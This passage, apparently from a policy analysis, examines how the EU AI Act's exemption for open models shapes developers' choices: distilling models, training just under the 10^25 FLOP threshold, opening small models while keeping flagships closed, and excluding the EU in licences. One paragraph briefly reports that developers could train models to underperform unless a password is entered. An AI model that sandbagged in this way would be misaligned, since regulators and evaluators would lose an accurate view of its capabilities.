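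The method of distillation also affects how much compute the company must count. If it made the small model by cutting layers out of the large one and training what remained, it would be starting from existing weights and would have to count the 6 × 10^25 FLOP that went into them. That would put the small model far above the threshold.

It is also uncertain whether the small model counts as separate, because the Commission mentions distillation as a technique that makes it hard to tell where a model begins and ends. The company's best argument for treating it as separate is that it had a large training run of its own.

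The Commission could still designate the small model as carrying systemic risk, whatever its compute. This is a real possibility if the large model is at the frontier and the small one comes close to it, but much less likely if the large model is a year old. The small model can keep the exemption until the Commission informs the company of its decision, and by then many people may have downloaded it.

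If the large model falls under the Act despite being private, as Andrš thinks possible, the company has to notify the Commission about it. The AI Office could then ask what else the company had made with the model, which might draw attention to the small one.

Yew and colleagues identified distillation as a possible way around the compute threshold. About a month after they presented their paper, the Commission published the Guidelines, which expressly exclude the compute used to train the parent model from the count. The official counting method therefore now includes what the researchers regarded as a loophole, at least until the Commission revises it.

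Developers would distil models even without the Act, because small models are cheaper to run. The model in the example uses a quarter of its parent's compute per answer. For a popular service, this saving could soon exceed the value of the exemption.

### Aiming just below the line

Developers can stay below 10^25 FLOP by using distillation or by stopping training earlier. A developer planning to use 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP would have to cut about a tenth of its compute and would lose little capability, but one planning to use 5 × 10^25 would have to cut four fifths. Any effect should therefore be limited to models that would otherwise be close to the threshold.

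The exemption would be only a small part of a developer's reason to stay below the systemic-risk threshold. Staying below it also avoids the risk duties in Article 55, which take far more work than the documentation the exemption waives, and closed developers can avoid those duties in the same way. If the exemption has an effect of its own, more open models than closed ones should end up just under the threshold.

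Outsiders can't easily check this, because few developers fully disclose their training compute. The larger Apertus 1.5 model is below the threshold, but a limited budget or supply of data would explain that just as well. The permitted margin of error adds to the difficulty, because a developer that honestly estimates 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP could have used up to about 1.25 × 10^25.

Developers may also make their models smaller for no legal reason if they misunderstand the threshold. The commentary on Huxiu equates 10^25 FLOP with about 70 billion parameters and concludes that larger Chinese models carry the full duties. But a dense model of that size reaches the threshold only after training on about 24 trillion tokens, and a mixture-of-experts model can have many more parameters and stay below it.

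Yew and colleagues expect some companies to hide capability as well as compute. A developer could report only the benchmarks on which its model does badly, or train the model to underperform unless the user enters a password. Researchers have shown that the password method is possible. It is riskier for the developer if the model is open, because anyone can test the weights for as long as they like or recover the hidden ability with further training.

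### Open small models and closed flagships

The exemption may also encourage companies to publish their smaller models and keep their best one closed, because only the smaller ones can qualify.

Meta is the clearest recent example. It introduced Muse Spark in April 2026 without publishing the weights. In August it released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that Meta's *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026) describes as "distilled from Muse Spark". Raschka explains in *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes* that Muse Spark itself was available only through Meta's API at that time. Glimmer would need about 56 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, so Meta can probably claim the exemption unless it built Glimmer from Muse Spark's own weights.

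In October Meta published a much larger model, Muse Spark Open, three days after launching Muse Wonder, a closed model that it considers more capable. Constantin (2026) writes in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* that the EU's exemption is built around this kind of split. This describes the law fairly, but it does not show that the law influenced Meta. Wang gave safety and capabilities as the reasons Meta "will generally not open-source our most powerful models".

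Other details at least partly support his explanation. Chen (2026) reports in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* that Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training and checked it against its internal risk framework before the release. Keeping Muse Wonder closed also protects a product that Meta can sell.

PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies Muse Spark Open as version 1.2 of Muse Spark. Constantin's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that in early September Meta already intended to publish that version but had not decided about the newer 1.3. Publishing an older version once a stronger one is ready is a common commercial strategy that makes sense even without the Act.

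Muse Spark Open may not be below the threshold. The model uses 42 billion of its 816 billion parameters for each token, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). By the usual formula, it would reach 10^25 FLOP after about 40 trillion tokens, and some developers have already trained models on 36 trillion. If Meta used more than 40 trillion, it gets no relief for this model.

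The timing of similar splits elsewhere also suggests that the exemption is not the main cause. Google has offered open Gemma models alongside its closed Gemini models since February 2024, months before the Act entered into force. The exemption may still make such a split slightly more attractive.

### Leaving out the EU

Some developers have avoided the Act's duties by excluding the EU from their licences. The exemption should make this less common for models below the systemic-risk threshold, because it removes some of the duties that come with serving the EU. It does not apply to models with systemic risk.

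A developer can avoid more duties by excluding the EU than by using the exemption. If a company outside the EU builds the developer's model into a product and sells it in the EU, and the developer has excluded the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", the company becomes the model's provider instead of the developer. The company would then have to document a model it did not train, and it could not claim the exemption, because a licence that excludes the EU does not give access to everyone.

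A licence term that excludes EU users may not be enough to keep a model outside the rules if people in the EU can still download the weights. A cautious developer would also block downloads from EU IP addresses. Delaying release in the EU has the same weakness, because copies published elsewhere would soon reach Europe.

Tencent has often used such exclusions. The December 2024 licence for its video generator HunyuanVideo does not apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea. In a forum post titled *Hunyuan License?*, Arunderan, a user in the EU, asked whether people there could use the model at all or publish videos made with it. Tencent's licences for Hunyuan 3D 2.0 (January 2025) and Hunyuan Image 3.0 (September 2025) contain the same exclusion.

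The AI Act alone does not explain this pattern well. The UK had no comparable law on general-purpose models when Tencent wrote these licences, and the Commission's rough test for general-purpose models does not cover models that make three-dimensional objects, such as Hunyuan 3D 2.0. Tencent may have had copyright or data protection in mind, or may have reused cautious standard wording.

Tencent then changed course with Hy3, a language model. The preview version, released in April 2026, still had geographical restrictions, but Willison (2026) noted in *tencent/Hy3* on 6 July that the full version was under Apache 2.0. Hy3 uses 21 billion parameters per token, so it would reach the threshold only after training on about 79 trillion tokens and can probably qualify for the exemption.

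The change came less than a month before the Commission gained its power to fine providers, but the timing is weak evidence that the two are connected. If Tencent had mainly wanted to avoid EU duties, it could have kept the exclusion. By opening Hy3 to everyone, it took on the duties to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. The exemption may have made this step easier, but it cannot have been the only reason.

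Tencent's desire for wider use better explains the licence change. The restrictions had hindered adoption, according to VentureBeat's *Tencent's Apache-licensed Hy3 takes on GLM-5.2 at half the size*, and users could try the new version free on OpenRouter for about two weeks. Tencent presented the licence as part of its commitment to openness and to an ecosystem with many models.

The exclusion in Meta's Llama 4 licence is narrower because it covers only multimodal models. The duties for general-purpose models apply to text models too, so they do not explain why Meta singled out models that process images. The regulatory uncertainty Meta gave as its reason could concern data protection law as well as the AI Act.

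### Data that could show an effect

Neither Yew and colleagues nor Kazeeva measured how the exemption has affected developers, and a few licence changes cannot establish cause and effect. A causal study would need a record of every significant open and closed release since about 2023, with its date, training compute, full licence history and availability in the EU. The record would also need to include where each developer is based and how it earns money.

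With this record, researchers could compare models that can qualify for the exemption with those that cannot, before and after the rules changed. The most useful cutoff for comparing licences is 18 July 2025, when the Commission published its list of disqualifying restrictions. If the exemption affects licence choices, user limits should have become rarer after that date among models between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP, but not among larger ones. Developers outside the EU should have responded more strongly, because the exemption also saves them the cost of a representative.

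Training and release decisions can also be compared before and after 2 August 2026, when the Commission's enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A change after that date would suggest that developers react more to possible fines than to the duties themselves. Both comparisons are imperfect because developers knew the text of the Act in advance and may have adjusted early, and because competition from Chinese models grew during the same period.

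Training compute figures would be the hardest data to obtain. The AI Office receives estimates for models above 10^25 FLOP, but it does not routinely collect them for models just below that threshold, which matter most here. It could ask providers for these figures and publish them in grouped form. Researchers could also interview the people who choose licences and plan training runs, though companies have little reason to admit that they trained a model to stay below a legal threshold.
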